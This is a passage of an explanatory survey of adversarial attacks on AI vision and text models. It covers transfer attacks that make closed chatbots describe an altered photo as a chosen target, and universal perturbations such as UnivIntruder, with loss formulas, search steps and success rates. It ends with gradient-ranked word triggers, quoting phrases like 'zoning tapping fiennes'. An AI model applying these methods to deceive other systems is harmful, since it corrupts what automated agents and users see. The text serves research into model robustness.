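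FOA-Attack's measured gain over M-Attack is modest. When Jia and colleagues retested both methods in 2026, FOA-Attack led by an average of 5 points across six commercial models. Zhao and colleagues tested five newer models, and FOA-Attack led by 4 to 8 points on four of them but trailed by 8 points on GPT-6 Luna.

### What IAU-FOA adds

IAU-FOA extends FOA-Attack and comes from a partly different team under the same lead author. It addresses a weakness visible in the example above. The wire mesh resembles neither the hen nor the straw, but the transport rules require it to be matched to some part of the target. The attack then uses part of its budget to make the mesh look like straw, perhaps by exploiting a quirk of one surrogate. IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for clusters with no good match. It divides each cluster's best similarity to any part of the target by the average over all clusters.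 In the example, this gives 1.4 for the monkey's body and 0.6 for the mesh, so the requirement to match the mesh's full share is weaker.

The second addition varies brightness and colour. At every step, IAU-FOA makes five copies of the altered image, with the brightness multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. It also scales the red, green and blue channels of each copy by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and averages the gradients from all five copies. This aims to find a perturbation that still works after a closed model processes the image in unknown ways.

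Like FOA-Attack, IAU-FOA adjusts the weight of each surrogate as the attack proceeds, but the two papers justify opposite rules. FOA-Attack gives less weight to an encoder on which the match is improving quickly, so that easy encoders do not dominate. IAU-FOA gives more weight to an encoder whose similarity score has just risen by a larger proportion. The IAU-FOA paper acknowledges that part of that rise may only reflect the change from a dark copy of the image to a bright one.

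For the main test, Jia and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and paired each with a random target photograph from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They changed no pixel by more than 16/255 and ran 300 steps on the same five surrogates as MPCAttack. Each closed model described both the altered photograph and its target, always with the prompt "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words". GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

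| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 21.9% | 28.5% | 42.5% | 53.5% | 31.2% | 30.9% | 34.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 29.6% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 58.1% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 38.3% | 45.4% | 63.0% | 72.3% | 50.6% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 39.0% | 45.3% | 62.1% | 72.4% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 58.9% |
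| IAU-FOA | 67.2% | 69.6% | 74.4% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

All the methods in this table used the same budget, surrogates and number of steps, so the differences come from how they match the images. IAU-FOA's lead is widest on the two GPT models.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried the attack on five newer models with the same 1,000 pairs. It succeeded 61.4% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack. These results are in one respect better evidence than those in the main table, because the researchers had used the six older models to choose the attack's settings.

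The attack's success seems to depend little on whether the original and target photographs already look alike. On the six commercial models in the main test, the average CLIP similarity between the two photographs was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested each version on 100 pairs with the same six commercial models:

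| Version of IAU-FOA | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5% |
| Standard transport instead of the relaxed kind | 81.2% |
| Equal weights for all surrogates | 80.0% |
| No patch matching | 69.2% |
| No brightness and colour variation | 67.5% |

Patch matching and image variation clearly help, contributing 16 and 18 points. The evidence for the other two refinements is weaker. With 100 pairs, the success rate on a single model has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over six models reduces this error, but by less than if each model had received different images.

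More detailed tests also cast doubt on the explanations for the smaller gains. Relaxing the transport rule equally for every cluster did no better than the standard rule (82.0% against 82.3% on three models), so any benefit must come from treating poorly matched clusters differently. Weighting the surrogates randomly gave 81.7%, slightly more than equal weights and about 4 points less than the paper's rule. Admix, an older image variation method, reached 81.8%, which suggests that varying the images matters more than how they are varied.

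Running the attack for more steps stops helping fairly soon. Average success rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then was 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. An attacker with full access can usually keep improving with more steps, as Schlarmann and Hein found with captions. A transfer attacker minimises a loss on the surrogate models, and beyond some point lowering that loss further doesn't help against the closed model.

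The IAU-FOA paper proves that standard optimal transport can improve transfer compared with pairing every cluster equally with every other, but the proof relies on strong conditions. With ten clusters and the paper's smoothing setting, each cluster's true counterpart must be closer than any other by more than 0.26 in cosine similarity. The matching gradients on the closed model must also point in the right direction. Jia and colleagues state that they have not shown these conditions to hold for any particular closed model, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

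### What counts as the same description

Caption-similarity scoring does not require a list of every acceptable answer. If the target photograph shows a hen, "a brown chicken in a yard" can count as a match without containing the word "hen". Using the closed model's own description of the target as the reference also avoids penalizing the attack when that description is odd.

It is difficult to decide what rating should count as a success. On the scale that Jia and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 means the same subject from a different perspective or with details missing, while one between 0.3 and 0.5 means only the same general theme. IAU-FOA's results use a cut-off of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues use 0.3, which they say they took from M-Attack. If a model describes a duck on a pond and the target photograph shows a hen in a yard, the attack might count as a success at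 0.3 but not at 0.5.

Under the instructions, GPT-4o should also give a high rating when one description adds information that does not contradict the other. An answer that mentions both a hen and a monkey could therefore pass. In Xu and Tang's test, most of the GPT-4o replies counted as successes also named the original subject. Jia and colleagues do not report how many of their successes still described the original subject.

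Counting keywords tests the attack without relying on a model to judge similarity. People wrote keywords for 100 target pictures, GPT-6 Astra wrote them for another 900, and Zhao and colleagues counted how many appeared in each answer. Against GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of the 1,000 pairs when judged by caption similarity. At least half the keywords appeared in 47% of the answers, and all of them appeared in 18%. So the attack can often replace the subject of a description, but it reproduces the whole scene much less often.

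Counting every answer that contains at least a quarter of the keywords as a success would overstate how well an attack works. About 9% of GPT-6 Astra's answers met that threshold under AttackVLM, but the attack's caption-similarity success was only 2%, and most of the keyword matches were probably coincidences. Chance matches do not inflate the caption-similarity scores in this way. Chain of Attack, a method that alternates between image and text updates, averaged 0.1% in the test by Jia and colleagues, so GPT-4o rarely accepted unrelated descriptions as matches.

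### Why 90% became 28.5%

The title of the M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the retest by Jia and colleagues, the same method reached 28.5% on GPT-5.5. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Success rate | Over 90% | 28.5% |
| Minimum similarity | 0.3 | 0.5 |
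| Image pairs | 100 in the main test | 1,000 |
| Surrogates | Three CLIP encoders | Three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B |

The stricter cut-off must account for some of the fall, but other results suggest that the change of model also mattered a lot. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack on older and newer models with a cut-off of 0.3 and 100 pairs. It succeeded 93% to 98% of the time on GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning they had the model do, and 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. They used GPT-6.1 Sol instead of GPT-4o as the judge for the newer models, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 50 points.

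Newer, more capable models are not always harder to attack. With the same cut-off, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 99% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (95%), and it rose from 67% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The companies do not disclose enough about their image encoders to explain this pattern.

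The number of image pairs also affects the result. IAU-FOA, with the same settings and the same six closed models, succeeded on 85.5% of 100 pairs but on 75.0% of 1,000. Jia and colleagues had chosen several settings by comparing results on 100 pairs, including the number of clusters and the weight of patch matching, so overfitting to those pairs is an obvious suspect. But two rival attacks that they did not tune in this way fell by almost the same amount:

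| Attack | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAU-FOA | 85.5% | 75.0% | 10.5 points |
| MPCAttack | 69.0% | 58.9% | 10.1 points |
| M-Attack-V2 | 63.8% | 53.7% | 10.1 points |

The smaller set was apparently easier, and the tuning seems to have added little. Either way, the 1,000-pair figures are the better guide. The easier set also makes the component test results look slightly too favourable, though it doesn't necessarily change their ranking.

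### Results on the newest models

Zhao and colleagues report results for GPT-6 Astra and other models from the same period. The table below shows success on 1,000 pairs, with a budget of 16/255 and a minimum similarity of 0.3. AnyAttack, in the first column, trains a network on a very large collection of images to produce perturbations, instead of searching separately for each image's perturbation.

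| Closed model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 39% | 87% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 72% | 78% | 88% |

Because the cut-off is looser, the 53% on GPT-6 Astra is not comparable with IAU-FOA's 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhao and colleagues did not test IAU-FOA on GPT-6 Astra, so these figures do not show how it would perform there. Neither team tested Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

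Individual figures are also unstable. For what appear to be identical settings and 100 pairs, the M-Attack-V2 paper reports results of 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and 76%, 58% and 72% on GPT-6 Luna. The paper does not explain the differences. The tests used the models' default sampling, which can produce a different answer each time, and this may be part of the reason. A 10-point gap between two attacks in a single test of this size is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

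A lower limit on pixel changes makes the attack much harder on some models. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% of 100 pairs for GPT-6 Astra and 98% for Grok 4.7. At 4/255, the rates were 13% and 57%. People can sometimes see the larger perturbations. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to sort altered and unaltered pictures, they recognised 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. The participants knew that some pictures had been altered, while an ordinary user would have no reason to check.

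More reasoning has done little to stop these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3, a model that can zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning. In some cases o3 identified the central area as uncertain and examined it, but its final answer still matched the target. On GPT-5, the attack succeeded 100%, 96% and 99% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. If the encoder's output already resembles its output for a picture of a hen, further reasoning starts from misleading information.

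### How far rival teams confirm the results

The code for IAU-FOA is public, but the results above come from its own developers. Competing teams have partly checked the older attacks by running each other's methods. Jia and colleagues found that M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 steer commercial models, and Zhao and colleagues found the same for FOA-Attack, using images that its developers had released. The evidence that targeted attacks transfer to closed models therefore comes from more than one laboratory.

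The rankings of the attacks are less certain. Jia and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack both scored about 45% on GPT-5.5 when they used the same five surrogates. Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks with those surrogates on GPT-6 Astra, where their own method, M-Attack-V2, scored 74% and MPCAttack scored 48%. The different closed models and scoring may explain why the results differ, but researchers also know best how to run their own method.

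The results for AnyAttack disagree more sharply. It succeeded on 0.6% of attempts in the commercial test by Jia and colleagues and on 22% to 39% in the test by Zhao and colleagues. The different cut-offs cannot explain this gap. AnyAttack's average similarity rating in the test by Jia and colleagues was 0.027, so at most 9% of attempts could have reached a rating of 0.3. The two tests also used different closed models and judges, but the gap may also come from how each team ran the attack. Jia and colleagues write that they gave AnyAttack the same surrogates and number of steps as IAU-FOA, although AnyAttack was designed around a trained network. Its score near zero is therefore weak evidence that the method itself does not work, and the same is true for Chain of Attack, which also scored near zero under those conditions.

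### What captioning tests leave out

Almost all these results come from asking a model to describe a picture. That makes the attack easier, because the description can leave things out and usually starts with the most prominent subject. A user might instead ask whether there is a monkey in the picture, how many animals it contains or what a sign says. Such questions direct the model to particular details, which the perturbation may have left intact. Even when the attacker had full access, the attack that put a visible frame around the picture seldom worked on one model if the wording of the prompt was new. Jia and colleagues used only one prompt, so their results do not show how well IAU-FOA works with others.

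The targets are also easy to tell apart from the originals. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on unusual starting images, and it made GPT-4o describe the chosen target for 97% of chest X-rays and 93% of aerial and satellite pictures. But the targets were still everyday photographs. A doctor would notice at once if a model described a chest X-ray as a hen. Making a healthy lung look diseased to the model would be more dangerous, but these experiments do not measure it. That attack could be easier because the two images are more alike, or harder because the difference between them is finer.

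Jia and colleagues submitted the altered images as digital files of 224 × 224 pixels, in some tests after compression or filtering. A printed picture in front of a camera would also vary in angle, distance, focus and lighting, and the camera would add noise. IAU-FOA imitates some of this by varying brightness and colour while it searches for a perturbation, but the researchers did not photograph any of the altered images. The evidence therefore applies best where an attacker can supply a file, such as on a website, through an upload form or as an email attachment.

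A false description may not lead to harm. A content filter might combine the model's answer with other signals, a person might check it, or the system might take no action based on the image. An automated agent that buys a product or approves a document based on one picture would have less protection. The experiments show that an attacker can often choose what a closed model reports seeing, and a two-crop version of M-Attack-V2 takes about 24 seconds of computing per image. The experiments do not measure how often the false report would lead such a system to take the action the attacker wants.

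## Can one perturbation turn any image into the chosen class?

A single perturbation can turn many images into the chosen class, though less reliably than one computed for a single image. The attacker computes this targeted universal perturbation once for each target and then adds it to every new picture. This would make it practical to alter all the photographs on a website or every frame of a video. The attacker could also give the perturbation to someone who lacks the skill to compute one.

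The objective averages the loss over n training images:

minimise over δ: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker's aim is for δ to work on images outside this training set as well.

### Why a universal pattern is harder to find

Suppose that slightly raising one pixel value lowers the loss for "hen" by 0.04 on the monkey photograph but raises it by 0.03 on a photograph of a truck. An attacker targeting only the monkey photograph gains 0.04, but one targeting both gains an average of 0.005 per image. Across thousands of pixels and images, many such effects cancel out. A search for one perturbation that works on every image also can't make use of what a particular picture contains. A perturbation might turn the monkey's pale face into part of a hen, but the next picture may have sky in the same place.

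An ordinary perturbation rarely works on images it wasn't computed for. *Make Anything Match Your Target* (Lu, Yu et al., 2026) computed perturbations with FOA-Attack and tested them on GPT-4o. They succeeded on 93% of the images they were computed for, but on only 3.3% of other images.

They also varied the number of training images for their own universal attack. The success rates on GPT-4o were:

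| Training images | Success on those images | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

A perturbation optimized on two images depends on those two, while one optimized on 20 fits its training images less well but has to rely on features that work more widely. Success on new images was still rising steeply at 20 training images, so a larger set might have raised it further.

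### How UnivIntruder works

The "hen" pattern on the squirrel monkey came from UnivIntruder, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. The attacker needs one public CLIP model, a public collection of labelled images and a list of the victim model's labels, but doesn't need to query the victim or have its training data. The public images don't have to belong to the victim's classes. To attack ImageNet classifiers, Xu and colleagues used a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, after removing the classes that the classifiers had learned.

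One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Take 64 public images and add the current pattern to each.
2. Distort each altered image at random.
3. Use CLIP to measure how the pattern has moved the embeddings, and compare this movement with the attacker's target.
4. Adjust the pattern to reduce the loss, and bring any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

The search runs for 5,000 rounds. Its main innovation is in step 3, where UnivIntruder compares changes in embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. For a public image x with label y, it computes

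image direction: Dₓ = E_I(x + δ) − E_I(x)

target direction: Dₜ = E_T(t) − E_T(y)

In practice, x + δ is the distorted version from step 2. If the public image shows a truck, Dₜ is the change in the text embedding when "hen" replaces "truck". The goal of the search is to move the image embedding in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues use directions so that the pattern does not adapt to peculiarities of the public images. For example, an embedding might have only two numbers, the first for blueness and the second for resemblance to a hen, and all the public images might have a blue tint. A clean image is at (0.4, 0.1), its altered version is at (0.4, 0.5), and the direction of "hen" is (0, 1). The altered embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with "hen", and the search could raise this to 1 just by removing the blue. That would use part of the budget on a correction that doesn't help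 with pictures without the tint. The image direction, from the clean to the altered embedding, is (0, 0.4). It already points towards "hen", and removing the blue would turn it away.

Using directions may also reduce the effect of the modality gap, which made it hard for earlier attacks to match images to text. Each direction is the difference between two image embeddings or two text embeddings, so any constant offset between image and text embeddings cancels out.

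The second component is a set of negative concepts, the names of all the victim's other labels. A pattern that merely moves images towards "hen" might move them just as far towards "partridge". UnivIntruder computes a direction Dⱼ for each negative concept in the same way as for the target, and minimises

loss = −log [exp(cos(Dₓ, Dₜ)) / (exp(cos(Dₓ, Dₜ)) + Σⱼ exp(cos(Dₓ, Dⱼ)))]

This is the cross-entropy loss for a classifier that chooses among the victim's labels. The negative concepts make CLIP, which accepts any text, approximate a classifier with a fixed list of labels. To make the text embeddings less dependent on wording, UnivIntruder averages them over several templates, such as "a photo of a hen" and "a blurry image of a hen".

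The third component is the random distortion in step 2, which rotates each altered image by up to 5 degrees, shifts and rescales it by up to 5%, flips it half the time, and blanks out three random rectangles. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment or on one small area will therefore fail in many rounds.

### Results on classifiers

With a budget of 32/255, UnivIntruder made classifiers output the target for an average of 96.5% of images on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes. The average was 94.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 67.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. (The paper also gives an ImageNet average of 69.7%, taken over seven families of classifier.) Many ImageNet classes closely resemble each other, so near misses are common, and the target was among a classifier's top five labels 95% of the time.

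Success on ImageNet ranged from 41% for Swin, a transformer-based classifier, to 85% for MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The target class mattered less, at least on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues tried five other targets there, and average success ranged from 90% for "dog" to 98% for "truck".

These rates depend on a budget twice as large as in most tests on closed models. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 96% at 32/255 to 93% at 24/255 and 71% at 16/255. The ImageNet rate would probably also fall well below 67% at 16/255.

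Xu and colleagues also removed each component in turn. The table gives the average over the four kinds of classifier in this test:

| Version of UnivIntruder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97% | 95% | 73% |
| Raw embeddings instead of directions | 97% | 87% | 58% |
| No negative concepts | 75% | 72% | 19% |
| No random distortions | 42% | 42% | 5% |

The random distortions matter most, and without them the attack almost completely fails on ImageNet. M-Attack's random crops serve a similar purpose. Negative concepts are nearly as important when the victim has 1,000 labels. The directions make no difference on CIFAR-10 but add 15 points on ImageNet, and in a further test on CIFAR-100 they helped more when the public collection was small.

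To see whether the method depends on CLIP, Xu and colleagues replaced it with two other encoders of images and text:

| Surrogate | Target is the top label | Target is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.7% | 95.5% |
| ImageBind | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| SigLIP | 51.5% | 78.5% |

ImageBind extends CLIP's embedding space, so its result is weak evidence that the method works with unrelated encoders. SigLIP is a better test because it uses a different training loss. With SigLIP, average success fell by 18 points to 51.5%, and success against ViT, another transformer-based classifier, fell from 63% to 15%. The average was still far higher than three earlier attacks achieved with CLIP as the surrogate, the best of which reached 28%.

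Class names work badly as targets when CLIP has not learned what they refer to. Names did badly for a collection of 83 celebrities' faces, but using four photographs of each person raised the success rate above 90%. Starting from a universal pattern can also reduce the number of queries a query-based attack needs. An existing attack on an ImageNet classifier needed an average of 10,522 queries at 16/255. Starting from UnivIntruder's pattern reduced the average to 2,350, and half the images needed no more than 12.

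### CleanSheet and the value of training data

CleanSheet (2024), the method that made Claude 3.5 identify a hen as a cat, also produces a universal perturbation, but its attacker has the victim's clean training data instead of CLIP. According to Xu and colleagues, CleanSheet trains several surrogate classifiers on this data and searches for a pattern that makes all of them output the target class. The pattern is meant to exploit features that any model would learn from the same data. Like a backdoor trigger, it produces the same label on almost any image, but the attacker doesn't tamper with the training data or the model.

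In Xu and colleagues' comparison of attacks on ImageNet, CleanSheet succeeded 53% of the time on average. Its success rate was 67% on VGG and 70% on DenseNet, but only 25% and 28% on the transformers ViT and Swin, perhaps because its surrogates were all small convolutional networks. On commercial search engines and chatbots it succeeded only 4% to 11% of the time, perhaps because those systems learned from very different data. Access to the training data therefore helps against a classifier trained on it, but not much against a general-purpose service. All these figures come from a team with a competing method.

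An attacker who has a classifier trained on the victim model's training data does about as well as UnivIntruder. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate, two attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image had average success rates of 65% and 67%. UnivIntruder has the advantage of needing no such classifier and using one perturbation for all images.

### Tests on search engines and chatbots

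Xu and colleagues then submitted 100 altered ImageNet photographs to commercial services by hand, with a budget of 16/255 and "hen" as the only target. On image search, UnivIntruder succeeded for 53% of images on Google, 68% on Taobao, 79% on JD and 84% on Baidu. (Taobao and JD are Chinese shopping sites.) These rates include results that resemble the target or belong to a similar category. The rates for exact matches alone were lower, but still above 40% on each service.

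On chatbots, the reported success rates were 80% for Claude 3.5, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. The full breakdown shows how much depends on replies that named two things:

| Reply | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The target and the real subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the target recognised as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
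| Only the real subject | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The first two rows count as successes. If only the first row counted, the average for the three chatbots would fall from 66% to 34%. Whether a reply that names both the target and the real subject is a success depends on the application. A program that searches descriptions for the word "hen" would get a false match, but one that searches for "monkey" would often still work, because 80% of GPT-4o's replies named the real subject.

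GPT-4o also detected something wrong in 24% of the pictures, and Claude 3.5 in none. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o does better than GPT-4 because it processes images and text together in one model. OpenAI has not published enough about either model for others to check this explanation.

The sample is small. Every percentage in the table is an even number, which would be very unlikely with 100 images per chatbot, so each may have received only 50. The standard error for GPT-4o's 54% is about 5 points with 100 images and 7 with 50. The three chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The results are good evidence that a universal pattern from one small CLIP model could steer commercial systems of that period, but they don't show how well it would work against GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

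A few individual examples suggest that UnivIntruder works on more systems than attacks that match an embedding exactly. In tests by Xu and colleagues, UnivIntruder fooled four systems. The adversarial illusions of Zhang and colleagues fooled two of them, which use a closely related encoder, but failed on GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator.

### Universal attacks since 2025

Lu and colleagues developed a universal attack that takes a picture as its target instead of a class name. They called it MCRMO-Attack in February 2026 and later renamed it TarVRoM-Attack. It adapts FOA-Attack's patch matching to many source images.

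Running FOA-Attack on a set of images produces gradients that vary greatly from one step to the next, because each step uses a random source image, a random crop of that image and a random crop of the target. TarVRoM-Attack uses four random crops of the target at each step instead of one, which cuts the gradient variance due to the target crop to a quarter. It also adds a fifth crop, centred where the surrogate's attention to the target is strongest.

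Another change concerns patches that have nothing in common with the target. TarVRoM-Attack finds each patch's highest cosine similarity r to any part of the target and gives the patch a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−r/0.2))

A patch with a similarity of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a similarity of −0.2 gets 0.27. Patches with high weights move towards the target, while the loss encourages those with low weights to keep their original features. IAU-FOA relaxes its matching rule for a similar reason.

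Finally, TarVRoM-Attack starts each search from a shared pattern rather than a blank one. To build it, the method computes rough patterns for 16 different targets, moves the shared pattern towards their average, and repeats this 125 times. The shared pattern is not specific to any target, but the attack can quickly adapt it to a new one.

For the main test, Lu and colleagues took 100 target pictures from COCO. For each target, they computed one perturbation with a budget of 16/255 from 20 images and tested it on 30 others. They measured success by caption similarity, with a cut-off of 0.3. UAP in the table is their adaptation of a 2017 method for universal perturbations, changed to match images the way FOA-Attack does.

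| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| UnivIntruder | 17.9% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| UAP | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

TarVRoM-Attack beat the best earlier universal attack by 24 points on GPT-4o, 20 on Gemini 2.0 and 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the three. Its low success on Claude may be due more to the surrogate models than to using one perturbation for every image. FOA-Attack reached only 18% on Claude even on the images its perturbations were computed for, and Zhao and colleagues found that success on an earlier Claude model depended heavily on the choice of CLIP encoders.

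UnivIntruder scored 17.9% on GPT-4o in Lu and colleagues' test and 54% in the original test by Xu and colleagues, but the tasks were different. In the original test, a reply only had to mention a hen, while Lu and colleagues required it to resemble the description of a particular photograph. This is difficult for an attack whose only information about the target is text. Lu and colleagues also used 100 targets instead of one.

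The 61.7% success rate reflects rather loose control. Lu and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's answers for three keywords for each target. At least one appeared in 52% of answers, at least two in 34.5%, and all three in 9.9%. The average similarity rating over all attempts was 0.27. Even if every failed attempt were rated 0, the successful ones would average only 0.44, which is below the cut-off of 0.5 in the main tests of IAU-FOA. Many of the successes must therefore share only a general theme with the target.

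Adding the components one at a time shows where the gains come from:

| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| UAP | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| With four target crops | 46.7% | 44.7% |
| And the attention-guided crop | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| And patch weights | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| And the learned starting pattern | 61.7% | 56.7% |

The crops and the starting pattern account for nearly all the improvement. The starting pattern also saves time, since 50 rounds from it gave 54.7% on GPT-4o, slightly more than 300 rounds from a blank pattern. But computing it takes 10,000 rounds (125 × 16 × 5), so an attacker would need about 40 targets to save as many rounds as it took to compute. In the published algorithm, both stages use the same pool of targets, so the benefit for a new target could be smaller.

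### Changing the prompt as well

Fang, Fang and Wang, in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, use queries instead of surrogates to find a universal perturbation, and they alter the prompt at the same time. Their method, MMAS, adds random noise to the current image perturbation, measures how much the loss changes, and estimates the gradient from the difference. It does the same for the prompt. It also restricts the image perturbation to certain scales of texture so that it doesn't fit particular images.

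MMAS perturbations made on LLaVA reportedly transferred to Gemini 2.0 in 41% of cases, GPT-4o in 38% and Claude 3.5 in 50%, while ordinary PGD stayed below 3%. However, these results are much weaker evidence for control over closed models than those of the two transfer attacks. MMAS changes the prompt by adding a vector to its embedding, which someone typing into a commercial chatbot cannot do. Its loss also requires the probability of the target answer, which Fang and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see. In the tests on open models, unaltered inputs scored between about 0.3 and 0.5 on the measure of attack performance. That measure cannot be a strict targeted success rate, because a model that nobody has attacked should hardly ever give the attacker's chosen answer.

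### How visible the pattern is

To test how visible UnivIntruder's changes are, Xu and colleagues showed ten volunteers 100 images altered at budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. The volunteers named what each image showed and rated it as normal, abnormal or without a visible pattern. Even at 32/255, where most patterns were perceptible, they called only 32.7% of the images abnormal. Their ability to recognise the subject fell by less than 10% as the budget rose. A person would therefore usually still recognise a monkey in an image that a classifier labels as a hen.

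Ordinary users would probably notice less than these experts, but ten people are too few for precise estimates. The study also did not test a weakness specific to universal patterns, which is that they repeat across images. Each image had a randomly chosen target, so the volunteers rarely saw the same pattern twice. If every photograph on a website carried the same pattern, a person looking through them or a program comparing them would have many more chances to spot it.

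The 67% success rate on ImageNet classifiers comes from patterns with a budget of 32/255. The tests on chatbots and search engines used less visible patterns, with a budget of 16/255, so the 67% rate does not apply to them.

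## How can words force a chosen label?

An attacker can also force a chosen label by adding words to a text or writing them on an object in a picture. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) gives two reasons why the gradient steps that work on pixels don't carry over directly to text. First, a text is a sequence of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "good" and "bad", so it can't change by tiny amounts as pixel values can. Second, it is hard to define a small change to a text. A pixel budget of 16/255 has no obvious equivalent, since the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

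### Ranking words, then testing them

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, and an attacker with full access can compute the gradient of the loss for that embedding. Following the gradient would lead to a vector that almost never belongs to a real token. Instead, the attacker uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the loss:

estimated change = (e′ − e) · g

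Here e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of the replacement, and g is the gradient. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker wants "A warm and funny film" labeled negative and may add one word at the start. The search begins with "the", which leaves the probability of "negative" at 5% and the loss at 3.0. For simplicity, each embedding has only two numbers. The embedding of "the" is (0.1, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is (−2, 1).

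| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Loss when tested | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plumbing | (0.6, 0.1) | −1.1 | 2.3 | 10% |
| gravel | (0.9, 0.8) | −1.0 | 0.6 | 55% |
| table | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 | not tested | |
| lovely | (−0.4, 0.3) | +1.1 | not tested | |

The estimate ranks "plumbing" slightly above "gravel", but only "gravel" changes the label when tested. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient describes the loss near the current embedding, and another word's embedding may be far away. The attacker therefore uses the estimate, which takes little compute, to shortlist candidates from tens of thousands of tokens, and then runs the model on the shortlist. To add several words, the attacker repeats this for each position until the loss stops falling.

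### Phrases that work on any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this search to find phrases that produce a chosen label on almost any input. They averaged the gradient over batches of examples, much as one averages over images to find a universal perturbation. They called the phrases triggers, although nobody had planted a backdoor in the models during training.

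The first model attacked was a classifier of film reviews. The attack could not use words that express an opinion, because adding "awful" would change what a review says. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The classifier had only two labels, so every error produced the label the attacker wanted. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer phrases worked better. One added word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten cut it to 13%.

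In the second task, a model is given two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. When Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. They had computed the attack on two models, but it also cut the accuracy of a third from 91% to 0.5%. Some of these answers are arguably reasonable, since a person might read "nobody" as a denial. The answers are harder to justify with "championship", which left all three models with an accuracy below 1%.

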